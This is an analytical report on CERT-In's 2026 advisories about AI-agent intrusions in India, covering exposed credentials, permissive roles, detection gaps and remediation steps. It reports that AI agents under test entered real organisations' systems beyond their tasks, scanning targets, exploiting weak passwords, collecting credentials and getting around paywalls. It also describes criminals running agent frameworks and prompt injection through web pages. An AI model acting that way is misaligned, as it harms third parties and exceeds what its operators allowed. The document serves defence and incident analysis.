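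Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis similarly told Business Standard that either a credential breach or unnecessary permissions would give an intruder easy access to information. The two together are worse, because an intruder who gets in with a stolen credential can use the extra permissions to reach more information.

In the attacks on lenders and payment firms that CERT-In reported on 9 October, the stolen API credentials must have had permission to move money. A credential that could only look up transactions would have exposed private information but could not have sent funds to a mule account.

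One weakness can also lead an intruder to another. At Equifax, the intruders started with one unpatched system. There they found a file of unencrypted user names and passwords, which gave them access to 48 databases unrelated to that system. Installing the patch would have kept them out. Even without it, encrypting the file or giving those accounts less access would have reduced the damage.

AI agents can follow such a path quickly. The Hacker News cites a case that Google's threat intelligence team reported in September 2026. Attackers who had taken over one cloud resource used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign in under six hours, collecting thousands of other organisations' credentials. Each of those credentials might open another system, depending on its role.

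This makes it hard to rank the weaknesses by severity. A test API with invented data seems unimportant, and a broad role does no harm while only the intended program uses it. An organisation that assesses each weakness separately could reasonably decide that none is urgent.

### Were the weaknesses really "conventional"?

CERT-In wrote that across all the recent incidents "the root weaknesses are conventional". The same kinds of weakness were involved in earlier breaches at Equifax (unpatched software), Capital One (a broad cloud role), Optus (a forgotten API) and Orange Spain (a login without multi-factor authentication). All four happened between 2017 and early 2024, and investigators did not attribute any of them to AI agents.

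Exposed credentials are also an old weakness. For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories and tested the credentials it found in July 2026. The oldest one that still worked had been public since 2009.

CERT-In had named most of these problems before it reported the incidents, in a May blueprint that listed exposed services, weak credentials, insecure APIs and misconfigured systems. The problems are not limited to India. Lojo (2026), in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, reported more than 100 serious flaws and advised security teams to check for exposed secrets and gaps in access control.

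CERT-In's list of root weaknesses also leaves out those that exist only because of AI. For example, it doesn't mention attackers hiding instructions in a web page to mislead an organisation's own AI assistant. The agents used weaknesses that security teams already knew how to fix.

The word "conventional" fits backend-as-a-service roles least well. Giving people too much access is an old mistake, but apps that rely entirely on database rules are newer than passwords or servers. AI app builders have also brought in developers who may not know such rules exist, so the "conventional" advice may be new to them.

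This evidence supports CERT-In's description of the weaknesses it listed. It doesn't establish that they caused the Indian incidents, because CERT-In hasn't published enough about individual cases for outsiders to check.

Even if the weaknesses are old, leaving them in place has become riskier. A forgotten API can go unnoticed for years, partly because searching for one is tedious. AI agents can keep searching for hours, and attackers can run many at once, as Kanchwala reports they did against Indian companies.

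## Which weaknesses were tied to agents under test, and which to criminals?

CERT-In tied only some of the weaknesses on its list to the agents under test. These were credentials and connection settings exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, and permissive cloud roles. It did not say which weaknesses the criminals used. The rest of the list covers all the recent incidents together, so outsiders can't tell whether a test agent or a criminal exploited an old API, for example.

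### Sorting the list

The table below shows which weaknesses the October advisory tied to the test cases. "Pooled list only" means that CERT-In named the weakness without saying which incidents involved it. The last column covers attacks on Indian financial firms, which the same criminals may or may not have carried out. That column draws mainly on IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*.

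| Weakness | Tied by the October advisory to | Reported in the attacks on financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials exposed in application configuration or public code repositories | Test cases | Stolen credentials, but not where they came from |
| Credentials exposed in client apps or public web pages | Pooled list only | Stolen credentials, but not where they came from |
| Payment API keys in plain text | Pooled list only | Stolen payment credentials, but not how the firms stored them |
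| Permissive cloud roles | Test cases | Attacks on cloud systems, with no mention of roles |
| Backend-as-a-service roles open to ordinary or anonymous users | Pooled list only | Not reported |
| Old, unused and test APIs | Pooled list only | Test systems open to the internet |
| Exposed management interfaces | Pooled list only | Badly configured servers open to the internet, type not given |
| Unpatched middleware | Pooled list only | Unpatched software |
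| Middleware with weak credentials or no multi-factor authentication | Pooled list only | Not reported |

CERT-In describes the tools and speed of the attackers in the criminal campaign but not how they got in, so no row has "criminal campaign" in the middle column.

Even so, the criminals probably exploited most of the weaknesses in the "pooled list only" rows. Each weakness on the list presumably turned up in at least one incident, and CERT-In's description of the test cases doesn't mention the ones in these rows. Payment keys are the clearest example, since the test agents read records while the criminals were after money. But the description is only a paragraph long and may leave things out.

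CERT-In's wording also leaves some doubt about how agents used permissive cloud roles. CERT-In listed the roles among the places where agents found exposed credentials and connection settings. The Hacker News took them to be a separate means of access, which would mean that an agent could reach the records without finding a credential first. If a role exposed a credential, the owner has to cancel that credential and narrow the role, but narrowing the role may be enough if it gave access directly.

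CERT-In also did not break the disclosures down by case, so it is unclear whether every test agent used an exposed credential or some relied entirely on a permissive role.

### The criminal campaign

CERT-In found the criminal campaign through its own threat hunting. It said the attackers were financially motivated and targeted "Indian entities". It did not say what kind of entities these were, or whether the attackers made their money by stealing funds directly, demanding ransoms or some other means.

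The attackers used publicly available "AI-native offensive-security frameworks". These are ready-made sets of software in which AI agents do much of the work of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Many companies pay specialists to attack their own systems for this purpose, but people can also use the same software on a system without its owner's permission.

CERT-In said that people continue to misuse and rebrand these frameworks. Anyone can copy open-source software and change its name. Rebranding makes the frameworks harder to track, because a defender who has read about one may not recognise it under another name, and several apparently different tools may be nearly the same program.

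CERT-In also saw a large number of deployments, or installed copies, in multiple countries. It took this as a sign that ready-made tools for AI-driven intrusion are widely available, which seems right. But it gave no figure. A deployment also doesn't show that an attack took place, and some copies may belong to security specialists working with permission. CERT-In did not say how many of the others were connected to India.

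In the campaign against Indian entities, the frameworks cut the time between first gaining access to a system and "final impact" from days to a few hours. CERT-In did not define final impact, but in a crime committed for money it presumably means the theft or other harm the attackers intended.

The attackers also ran several agents in parallel, for hours to days. This saves time when the tasks don't depend on each other. For example, searching 40 systems at 15 minutes each would take one person ten hours, but ten agents working at the same speed would need only one hour. The saving is smaller for steps that have to happen in order, because no agent can use a password before one of them has found it.

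The operations lasted for days and the attacks took a few hours, but the two figures probably cover different periods. An operation can include the search for a way in, before the attackers have any access, and it can involve several victims, each harmed within hours of the attackers getting in.

In its 20 November advisory, CERT-In again reported attacks of this kind, in which attackers had used agent frameworks to target companies, technology providers, government organisations, and academic and research institutions. It did not say how many succeeded.

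That advisory also linked unpatched software to AI-driven attacks more directly than the October one. It said attackers were using the frameworks to quickly prepare exploits for known flaws, partly by analysing software updates. An update shows what the maker changed, which can reveal where the flaw was. CERT-In did not say whether these attackers were behind the campaign it had described in October.

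### Attacked again after a partial repair

Some victims of the criminal campaign repaired their systems incompletely. The attackers returned to them within days and attacked on a greater scale.

A victim can easily leave a repair incomplete without realising it. Suppose a lender discovers that an intruder used a stolen key, so it cancels the key and issues a new one. If the intruder got the first key through a flaw in unpatched middleware, they can use the same flaw to read the new key. The second attack may also take less work, because the intruder already knows how the lender's systems fit together.

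The finding shows that the attackers were willing to come back quickly, but CERT-In did not say what the victims had left unrepaired or how many of them the attackers revisited. "Greater scale" could mean that the attackers entered more systems or took more money. CERT-In also did not compare these victims with ones that had repaired everything, so the finding doesn't show how much protection a full repair gave.

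CERT-In described the same pattern in the attacks on financial firms. In November, according to IANS, the agency was still receiving reports of successful intrusions, some from organisations that had taken corrective measures after its earlier warnings. In several cases, the attackers returned to firms that knew about weaknesses but had not fully dealt with them.

The agents under test also returned to the same exposed credentials, in their case because the affected organisations had not detected the access and so did not know there was an incident to respond to.

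### The attacks on lenders and payment firms

CERT-In first warned about the attacks on financial firms in advisory CIAD-2026-0046, issued on 9 October. The targets included digital lenders, payment providers, wallet operators and non-banking financial companies (firms that make loans without a bank's licence). The attackers used stolen API credentials to move money to mule accounts.

The October warning left the role of AI uncertain. The Hacker News reported only that the attackers may have used AI-assisted tools.

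CERT-In was more definite in an early November advisory, which Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In: AI Cyber Gang Targets Banks, Fintech Firms* (2026) describes as an update to the 9 October warning. It called the campaign "Crafty Falcon" and added cryptocurrency exchanges to the known targets. IANS reported that the attackers used publicly available AI platforms, which could write attack scripts for a particular victim and carry out large parts of an attack with minimal human help. The attackers made small transfers to test a system before trying larger ones, and they increasingly attacked on weekends and holidays, when fewer people were watching.

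CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) quoted CERT-In as calling the threat "active and ongoing". The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), a government body that helps police deal with online crime, issued its own warning. Free Press Journal reported that I4C had found unauthorised transactions worth several crore rupees (one crore is 10 million) in individual cases. I4C also said that the attackers got in through unpatched software or badly configured servers, then deleted records to hide what they had done.

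Crafty Falcon could well be the criminal campaign in the 15 October advisory, though CERT-In does not appear to have said so. In both, the attackers wanted money, used publicly available AI attack tools and returned to victims whose repairs were incomplete. CERT-In reported the two within a few weeks of each other.

The similarities are not strong evidence that one group was responsible, because anyone can download the tools, most criminals want money, and any attacker has reason to return to a victim whose weakness is still open. On 20 November CERT-In listed the exploitation of payment systems and the misuse of open-source agent tools as separate threats, but one group could be responsible for both.

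Stolen payment credentials, unpatched software and test systems open to the internet are so far known only from the attacks on financial firms. If CERT-In confirmed a link between those attacks and the criminals in its October advisory, these would become weaknesses the criminals are known to have used, which would fill much of the gap in the table.

The name Crafty Falcon doesn't identify the attackers. Bishnu J wrote in *India's cyber agency flags payment fraud across financial services* that CERT-In had identified a hacking group and named several of its tools, at least two of them linked to China. If those tools are publicly available, their origin is weak evidence of who used them.

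### How much faster were the agents?

All the timings CERT-In gave under the heading "Weaknesses exploited at machine speed" came from the criminal campaign. For the agents under test, it reported only that they had reused exposed credentials, not how long they took to find one or to reach the records. They may also have worked at machine speed, but CERT-In published no evidence that they did.

A case from outside India makes the timings reported for criminals more plausible. According to The Hacker News, attackers in a campaign that Google reported in September 2026 used agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours.

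Google's "under six hours" and CERT-In's "a few hours" measure different things. Google's figure includes the time the attackers spent planning and building the campaign, and it ends with the collection of credentials, which an attacker would still have to use to steal money or data. CERT-In's figure starts when the attackers got into a victim's system and ends with the final harm. The Google case therefore shows that agents can do a lot of an attacker's work in under six hours, but it can't confirm CERT-In's measurement.

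CERT-In did not say how many intrusions its figure covers, or whether "a few hours" was typical or the fastest case. The figure would be strong evidence of the campaign's usual speed if CERT-In timed dozens of intrusions and most took a few hours, but if it timed only two, they might have been unusually easy targets.

CERT-In said the time had fallen from "days" but did not say whose attacks had taken that long. It could have meant earlier attacks by the same criminals, or its general experience of human intruders.

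The choice matters because human intruders also differ in speed. An attack that took a few hours would be much faster than a slow intruder's, but perhaps only slightly faster than a skilled one's.

Weak defences could also explain part of the attacks' speed. An intruder who finds a working payment key in plain text may need only a few hours, with or without AI. To separate the effect of the agents from that of the weaknesses, CERT-In would have to compare attacks by agents and by people on similarly protected organisations. It has published no such comparison.

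Agents may increase the number of attacks more than the speed of each one. A skilled person can break into one company in an afternoon but can't easily break into ten at once. Someone running agents in parallel might manage it, and might also find it easier to return to earlier victims and check what they hadn't fixed.

The missing baseline is less of a problem for an organisation planning its defences, which needs to know how quickly an attack can finish, whoever or whatever carries it out. A security team that leaves at six on Friday evening and returns at nine on Monday is away for 63 hours, and an attack that takes a few hours could easily finish in that time.

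## Why did none of the affected organisations notice?

CERT-In did not explain why the organisations in the disclosed test cases did not notice the agents' access. In the October advisory's opening summary, it wrote that they "could not" detect it on their own, which suggests they lacked the means. But the agency published nothing about their tools or records, so any explanation must be inferred from how the agents got in and what they did once inside.

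The disclosed cases also leave out any in which the defences worked. If an organisation blocked an agent at the first attempt, there was no access for the AI company to disclose.

### How often outsiders notice first

Organisations often learn of an intrusion from someone else. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that the company, which is part of Google, carried out into targeted attacks in 2025. It gives these figures for who first revealed the intrusion:

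| Who revealed it | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Victims did better than in 2024, when they found 43% of intrusions themselves. The figures probably overstate how well victims detect intrusions, because Mandiant can only investigate an intrusion that somebody has found, and its clients can afford to hire it.

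Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 when an outsider told them. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

IBM's studies found much longer times. *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), from the security professionals' association ASIS International, reports that organisations in IBM's 2026 study took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, six days more than in 2025. NDTV (2025) gave IBM's 2025 figure for India as 263 days, 15 fewer than in 2024. IBM's global study for 2025, the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), drew on interviews with people who knew about breaches at 600 organisations.

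IBM's figures include the time taken to contain a breach and are means, while Mandiant's are medians. A few very long cases can raise a mean a lot. If nine intrusions last 10 days each and a tenth lasts 910, the median is 10 days and the mean is 100. Both companies sell security services, but missing an intruder for weeks doesn't look unusual in either set of figures.

### A valid key raises no alarm

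Much security software looks for signs of a break-in, such as malicious programs, repeated failed logins or requests written to exploit a known flaw. An agent with a working key may produce none of these. It doesn't need to install anything, its first login succeeds, and its requests look like ordinary ones.

An agent using a program's key may also be less conspicuous than one using an employee's password, because programs routinely open records in quick succession overnight. If an accountant's login opened a new record every second at three in the morning, a security team might well ask why.

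Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis told Business Standard that access of this kind makes an intrusion "invisible to any security measures". That is fair for measures that look for signs of force, but "any" goes too far. Ganesh Iyer of Trellix told the newspaper that businesses using AI-powered defences should ask for concrete evidence that the system can spot misuse of a valid credential, which they could hardly get if such misuse were always invisible.

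Acronis and Trellix sell security products, so both benefit when companies worry about what they can't see. Iyer's advice is still useful to buyers, who can ask Trellix the same question.

### What the records would have to show

To distinguish an outsider using a program's key from the program itself, an organisation needs to know where each request came from, what was requested and how much data was returned. In the clinic example, suppose the appointment-reminder program's role is as broad as the staff's. The invented records below show one ordinary use of its key and one use by an outsider.

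| Recorded detail | Reminder program | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Reminder key | Reminder key |
| Result | Accepted | Accepted |
| Time | 17:00 | 17:20 |
| Sent from | The clinic's server | An unfamiliar address |
| Data requested | Tomorrow's appointments | All medical notes |
| Records returned | 60 | 48,000 |

If the clinic records only the first three details, the two uses look much the same. The last three distinguish the outsider, but many systems don't record them unless someone turns that logging on. Amazon's and Google's cloud services, for example, log administrative changes by default, but customers have to turn on most logging of data reads. A busy database can produce a huge number of these entries, and the customer usually pays to store them.

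Someone also has to compare the entries with normal use. A new address may only mean that the clinic has moved the program to another server, and a large read may be a backup. If every such change sets off an alarm, staff soon learn to ignore the alarms. The comparison is harder when several programs share a key, because the record shows which key was used but not which program used it.

Smaller firms are less likely to have any of this in place. They may have no security staff, and their hosting plans may keep logs for only a few days. The Free Press Journal reported that CERT-In's April advisory described micro, small and medium enterprises as particularly vulnerable because of their limited security infrastructure and resources. But CERT-In has not said how large the organisations in the test cases were, so lack of money may not be the explanation.

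Logs can also be deleted before anyone needs them. Mandiant says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, which it considers too short. In cases involving one stealthy piece of malware, the intruders had been inside for an average of 393 days, and the victims could no longer work out how the intruders got in. CERT-In's 2022 directions require organisations in India to keep logs for 180 days, which may still be too short when an AI company takes months to find its agent's intrusion.

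### Why reading leaves few signs

Encrypting a company's files stops its work, so the staff notice within hours. Attackers who want a ransom must also tell the victim what they have done, which is why they revealed 44% of the ransomware cases in Mandiant's figures.

People also tend to notice when data has been changed, though more slowly. A customer complains about a wrong balance, or the accounts don't add up at the end of the month. The owner of stolen money has every reason to report the theft.

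Reading a customer database doesn't change it, so the database keeps working and the people whose details the agent read notice no difference. The only sign may be a log entry, if the system keeps a log. Criminals sometimes reveal a theft by selling the data or using it for extortion. An agent under test has no reason to do either, so the agents in the disclosed cases were less likely than most criminals to give themselves away.

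### Why the AI companies could find it

AI companies usually keep a transcript of each test, including the agent's commands, the replies it received and often the model's written reasoning. They also know what task they set, so any contact with an unrelated organisation's system stands out. The victim has to find the same few requests among all those from its customers, staff and software.

CERT-In has not described how the companies in the Indian cases carried out their reviews, but Anthropic has published an account of a similar review, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

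Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into Hugging Face, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

But the earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without noticing it either. The company acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which sources said OpenAI took a week to notice what its agent had done to Hugging Face.

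Even a deliberate search can miss cases. Anthropic had used AI agents to go through the transcripts, but the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident, from January. If the victim had been an Indian organisation that kept its logs for only the legal minimum of 180 days, it would have deleted the relevant ones by then.

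Anthropic kept looking for further cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published six days before CERT-In's advisory, describes less serious ones, including some in which Claude got around a website's restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency involved.

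### Poor monitoring, or a new kind of intruder?

The affected organisations may have missed the intrusions because they failed at basic monitoring, or because their defences were built to catch human intruders and don't work well against agents. An organisation that never kept proper logs can start keeping them, but if agents evade good monitoring, organisations need better ways to detect them.

Ross McKerchar of Sophos supports the first reading. He argued that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decided the outcome in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Sophos sells products for those fundamentals, but the Anthropic cases partly support his argument. Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and in one incident it scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into a company's application. This activity was easier to notice than reading records with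 a valid key, and conventional monitoring can detect much of it. At least two of the three victims still missed it. One victim was a security company, though Anthropic did not say whether it was among those two.

Human intruders have gone unnoticed in the same way. The person who copied Capital One's customer data in March 2019 also used valid credentials. The bank, which was large and had a substantial security staff, learned of it that July from an outsider's email. Mandiant found that some intruders stay for more than a year, often by using legitimate credentials instead of malware.

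Hugging Face provides the best evidence that a victim can detect an agent's intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the July intrusion itself, before it knew whose agent was responsible. Its detection system uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's disclosure.

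That agent was far easier to notice than one that only reads records. It ran its own code on Hugging Face's machines, collected credentials and moved between groups of servers, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped. By contrast, IBM, which sells AI and automation for security, found in *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) that 68% of the Indian organisations it surveyed made limited or no use of them.

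Elastic, another security vendor, matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules that its customers could already turn on. This suggests that agents leave traces that existing tools can recognise. But picking the right rules is easier after an attack than before one, and Elastic was advertising its own rules.

Some of the advice in the Indian coverage suits agents that a company runs itself. Sunil Sharma, also of Sophos, told Business Standard that organisations should treat each AI agent as a distinct identity with its own limited access. Atul Arya of Blackstraw, which sells digital transformation services, wanted a person to approve any consequential action an agent takes. Neither measure would have revealed someone else's agent using a key that belonged to the company's own software. Sharma also suggested keeping logs and monitoring continuously, which is closer to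 what the affected organisations seem to have needed.

On this evidence, poor monitoring is the more likely explanation for the test cases, since a person who used the same keys to read the same records would probably have gone unnoticed too. "Basic failure" may be too harsh, though, because misuse of a valid key is one of the harder things to detect, and Capital One missed it with far more resources than most firms have. The organisations' logs could settle the matter. Someone should have noticed if 48,000 records went to an unfamiliar address, but better monitoring might not have helped if the agent's requests looked the same as ordinary ones.

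The second reading is more convincing for response, because attacks as fast as those in the criminal campaign can end before a weekly log review. CERT-In's May blueprint had already warned that organisations could no longer rely solely on periodic assessments. The agent in the Hugging Face case moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

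## What did CERT-In tell organisations to fix?

CERT-In told organisations to find and replace their exposed credentials, close APIs they no longer need and cut permissions back to what each user or program requires. The Hacker News gives these steps in the most detail. CERT-In also told them to apply its May guidance, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), as a baseline. The blueprint covers many topics, including software updates, logins, monitoring and incident reporting.

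### Matching the steps to the weaknesses

In the table below, the steps on credentials, permissions and APIs come mainly from the October advisory. Those on management interfaces, middleware, logins and monitoring come from the blueprint.

| Weakness | What CERT-In recommended |
|---|---|
| Credentials exposed in code, repository history, configuration files, client apps or web pages | Search for them, replace any you find, remove them from the history and confirm the repair from outside. Scan every commit and build. |
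| Payment API keys in plain text | Keep credentials out of code, configuration files and databases. Manage them separately as secrets. |
| Cloud and backend-as-a-service roles that are too broad | Apply least privilege. Keep privileged keys out of client apps. Test what an anonymous user can reach. |
| Old, unused and test APIs | Keep a full list of APIs. Shut down old, unused and test APIs and accounts. |
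| Exposed management interfaces | Reduce unnecessary exposure, secure remote access and monitor what the internet can reach. |
| Unpatched middleware | Patch it or protect it in another way, within 12 hours to five days. |
| Weak credentials or no multi-factor authentication | Require a second proof for critical access. Control and review administrators' accounts. |
| Access that nobody detected | Collect logs in one place, monitor API and cloud activity, and look for unusual behaviour. |

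According to The Hacker News, CERT-In wanted organisations to look for credentials in their code and its past versions, configuration files, the apps they give to customers, and cloud storage. It also wanted them to check CI/CD variables, which are settings for the automated system that tests, builds and releases software. Developers often put keys in these variables to keep them out of the code, but the system can print a key in its logs by mistake. Cloud storage often holds backups, and an old backup may include a configuration file from before the company removed its credentials.

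A build tool may have added a key to the finished app or web pages that customers receive, so someone has to check those as well as the source code.

The organisation confirms a repair by checking, from outside its own network, that the public copy no longer shows the key and that the system rejects it. A check from the office can mislead because many systems give the office network access that they deny to everyone else.

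The search covers past leaks, and scanning every commit and build should prevent many new ones. Scanning commits can stop a developer from uploading a key, and scanning builds can catch a key that the build tool has added.

To list all its APIs, including those its developers have forgotten, an organisation has to check what its servers are running and which addresses receive requests, as well as ask the developers. Before closing an API permanently, the organisation can switch it off for a few days while someone is available to turn it back on if a partner complains. CERT-In's step also covers old accounts. A former employee's account or one created for a test can stay valid for years.

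Least privilege is easier to apply when the owner can see which permissions a program uses. Large cloud services can report this, and the owner can then remove the unused permissions. A report that covers only the past three months may be misleading, because a program that prepares annual accounts will appear to need no permissions.

The owner of the clinic's app from the earlier example could test what an anonymous user can reach by requesting medical notes from the database without logging in. The request should fail. This test would reveal the forgotten rule that opened everything to everyone, but it would miss the mistake that let each patient read everyone else's appointments. To find that mistake, the owner would need to create accounts for two invented patients and check whether one can read the other's appointments.

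### Why the order of repair matters

Removing an exposed key from a public repository does not stop it working. The key works until its owner cancels it, and other people and public archives may already have copies. Cleaning the repository's history before cancelling the key leaves it usable during the clean-up, which can take days if several developers have to stop work and replace their copies of the project.

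Cleaning the repository first can also create a false sense of safety. People may then put off cancelling the key, because it seems less urgent and could stop a program from working.

The owner should therefore cancel the key before cleaning the history. In most cases it makes sense to set up a replacement before cancelling, so that programs using the key can switch over without interruption. If there are signs that an intruder is using the key, the owner should cancel it immediately, even though some services will stop.

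Someone should also save the logs before changing anything, because they may expire or be overwritten. The owner needs to find out early how the key leaked. If the process that published the old key is still running, it will publish the new one too. Incomplete repairs of this sort may be part of the reason criminals could attack some victims again within days.

### A worked example: a small lender

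Suppose a lender with 30 employees makes small loans through a phone app. It has two developers, an operations manager and an outside contractor who looks after its cloud account. On Tuesday 3 November 2026, after reading CERT-In's advisory, the senior developer scans the company's public repositories. The scan finds a database user name and password in a commit from February 2024. A developer deleted them from the file the next day, but they are still in the repository's history and still work.

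The table shows the repair in the order the lender should carry it out.

| Step | Who does it | What may break | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and look for anyone using the key now | Contractor | Nothing | A second person can open the saved copy |
| List the programs that use the key | Senior developer | Nothing, but the list may be incomplete | Compare it with the database's own record of connections |
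| Give each program its own new key, with only the permissions it needs | Both developers | A program may lack a permission | Each program finishes its normal work |
| Cancel the old key and end open connections | Senior developer, once the manager agrees | Any program missing from the list | The database refuses the old key |
| Block connections to the database from the internet | Contractor | Suppliers or staff working remotely may lose access | A connection from a home network fails |
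| Remove the key from the history | Senior developer | Colleagues' unfinished work | A fresh copy of the repository passes a full scan |
| Search the saved logs for past misuse | Contractor | Nothing | Someone has explained every unfamiliar address |
| Scan every new commit and build | Junior developer | False alarms may delay a release | The scan blocks a fake key |

The contractor sees no unfamiliar connections that morning, so the lender has time to prepare. The developer finds that two programs use the key: the server behind the loan app and a program that sends repayment reminders at night. Both had full access to the database. The reminder program needs only names, phone numbers and due dates, so its new key lets it read only those.

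At three in the afternoon, the manager agrees to cancel the old key. Common databases don't disconnect a program that has already logged in when its password changes, so an intruder with an open connection could keep reading data. The developer therefore ends all connections made with the old key, and the legitimate programs reconnect with their new ones.

The developer then tries the old key from inside the company's network, where the database still accepts connections, and the database rejects it. Testing only from outside could have wrongly suggested that the key was disabled, because once the contractor has blocked outside connections, every attempt from the internet fails, even with a valid key.

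On Thursday, a program that sends a report to a credit bureau fails. Nobody had listed it because it runs only on the fifth of each month. Restoring the old password would be the quickest fix, but it would also restore access for anyone who had copied it. The developer instead creates a new key for the program, and the report goes out a few hours late.

Cleaning the history takes until the following week. The junior developer has two weeks of unfinished work based on the old commits and has to move it to the new version. Both developers then delete their old copies of the project, because uploading work from one would put the key back in the public repository.

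The logs cause the most difficulty because the lender keeps them for only 180 days. They go back to early May 2026, but the key had been public since February 2024. Even if the contractor finds nothing suspicious, the lender can say only that it has no sign of misuse in the past six months, since it cannot check the 27 months or so before that.

Suppose instead that the logs show an unfamiliar address downloading borrowers' records in August. The lender then has to report the incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it, although the access happened months earlier. Kanchwala reported that CERT-In also advised organisations that confirm unauthorised access to treat their systems as compromised until forensic checks clear them. The old key could change data as well as read it, so the intruder may have created another account or altered a borrower's bank details, and cancelling the key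 would not reverse those changes.

### The May blueprint and its deadlines

CERT-In wrote the blueprint for all kinds of organisations. It sets out 12 principles, including "assume breach" (preparing for an intruder who has already got in) and "zero trust" (continually checking users and programs instead of trusting them because they are on the internal network). Most of its 38 pages are tables that pair an aim with examples of suitable measures.

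The most specific part is a table of times for dealing with flaws:

| What the organisation finds | What CERT-In expects |
|---|---|
| A flaw that attackers are known to exploit, affecting "internet-facing and crown-jewel systems" | Contain it immediately, then patch it, reduce the risk or remove the exposure within 12 hours where feasible |
| A critical flaw exposed to the outside | Patch it, reduce the risk or remove the exposure within one day |
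| A flaw that attackers are known to exploit, affecting internal systems | Patch it or reduce the risk within one day, unless other documented protections are in place |
| A critical flaw in an important internal system | Patch it or reduce the risk within three days |
| A high-severity flaw | Patch it or reduce the risk within five days, according to priority |
| A flaw with no patch yet | Use temporary protection until one is available |

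Crown-jewel systems are those whose loss would harm an organisation most. The wording does not make clear whether the 12 hours apply only to crown-jewel systems that face the internet or also to other internet-facing systems, so a small company's public website may or may not be covered.

CERT-In's 12-hour limit is easier to meet because it doesn't require a patch. An organisation can instead take the faulty system off the internet or restrict who can connect to it. Blocking outside access to a faulty management page may take minutes, which gives the organisation time to test the patch properly. This doesn't work for a system that customers have to reach, such as a lender's app server.

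When there is no patch, CERT-In suggests isolating the system, restricting access, turning off the affected feature or monitoring more closely. Another option is a web application firewall, which inspects requests and blocks those that look like an attack. These measures can reduce the risk until a patch is available, but a firewall rule written for one form of an attack may miss another.

CERT-In did not specify when the time limits start. If they start when the software's maker announces the flaw, an organisation that hears about it a day later has already missed the shortest deadline. If they start when the organisation finds the flaw in its own systems, as the table's heading "Finding Type" suggests, a company with poor records could leave a flaw open for months without missing any deadline. Equifax had a 48-hour rule, but it didn't help with a system the company's scan had missed.

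The blueprint calls its patching times "indicative", and CERT-In "encouraged" organisations to apply its recommendations according to their own risks, although The Hacker News (2026) wrote in May that CERT-In "mandates" 12-hour patching. Walia, Chandra and Prakash (2026), lawyers at Khaitan & Co, also considered the blueprint non-binding, but thought it signalled what regulators expect. They added that the threat of an AI-enabled incident might soon lead the government to intervene. The October advisory, issued less than five months later, gave the government another reason to intervene.

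The blueprint also includes the six-hour limit for reporting incidents, which comes from the binding directions of 2022. An organisation that misses this limit may have broken the law, whereas the blueprint's deadline of less than two days for installing critical patches is only a recommendation.

CERT-In's patching times are short compared with those of a few years ago. In 2021, the US agency CISA generally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws that attackers were already exploiting. CERT-In's April advisory asked for critical patches within 24 hours. The blueprint allows more time for internal systems and less for the most urgent cases. This distinction is sensible because staff who have to treat every critical flaw as an emergency may get to the dangerous ones late.

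No row in the table mentions exposed credentials. The same chapter also covers misconfigurations, insecure APIs and "weak identities", so CERT-In may have meant the times to apply more widely. A working key in a public repository most resembles a critical flaw exposed to the outside, so its owner would have one day to act. If someone is already using the key, the 12-hour limit would fit better. The lender in the example cancelled its key within hours, which would meet either limit.

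The blueprint contains little else about leaked keys. It mentions "secrets management" and credential revocation once each, the first as one of six measures for protecting applications and APIs and the second as part of responding to an incident. An organisation that had followed it closely since May could still have overlooked a key in an old commit. In October CERT-In named the places to search and explained what to do with any key found there.

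The blueprint is more useful for checking repairs. In it, CERT-In recommends rescanning after a fix, inspecting the settings and hiring specialists to try to break in. It also recommends independent audits, where applicable by firms on its approved list.

CERT-In also proposed a 60-day timetable:

- **Days 0 to 7.** Identify the important systems and those facing the internet, require multi-factor authentication for critical access, install the most urgent patches, reduce unnecessary exposure, turn on logging and decide who reports incidents.
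- **Days 8 to 30.** Start continuous monitoring, test cloud systems and APIs, check suppliers and practise restoring backups.
- **Days 31 to 60.** Run simulated attacks, automate more of the defence and keep testing whether the protections work.

The measures set for the first week would close the most openings for the least money, but there are many of them. A company that has never listed its systems would struggle to do that in seven days, let alone patch them all. The timetable also leaves API testing until the second phase. After October, an organisation with old APIs might reasonably test them sooner.

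### What CERT-In asks of small enterprises

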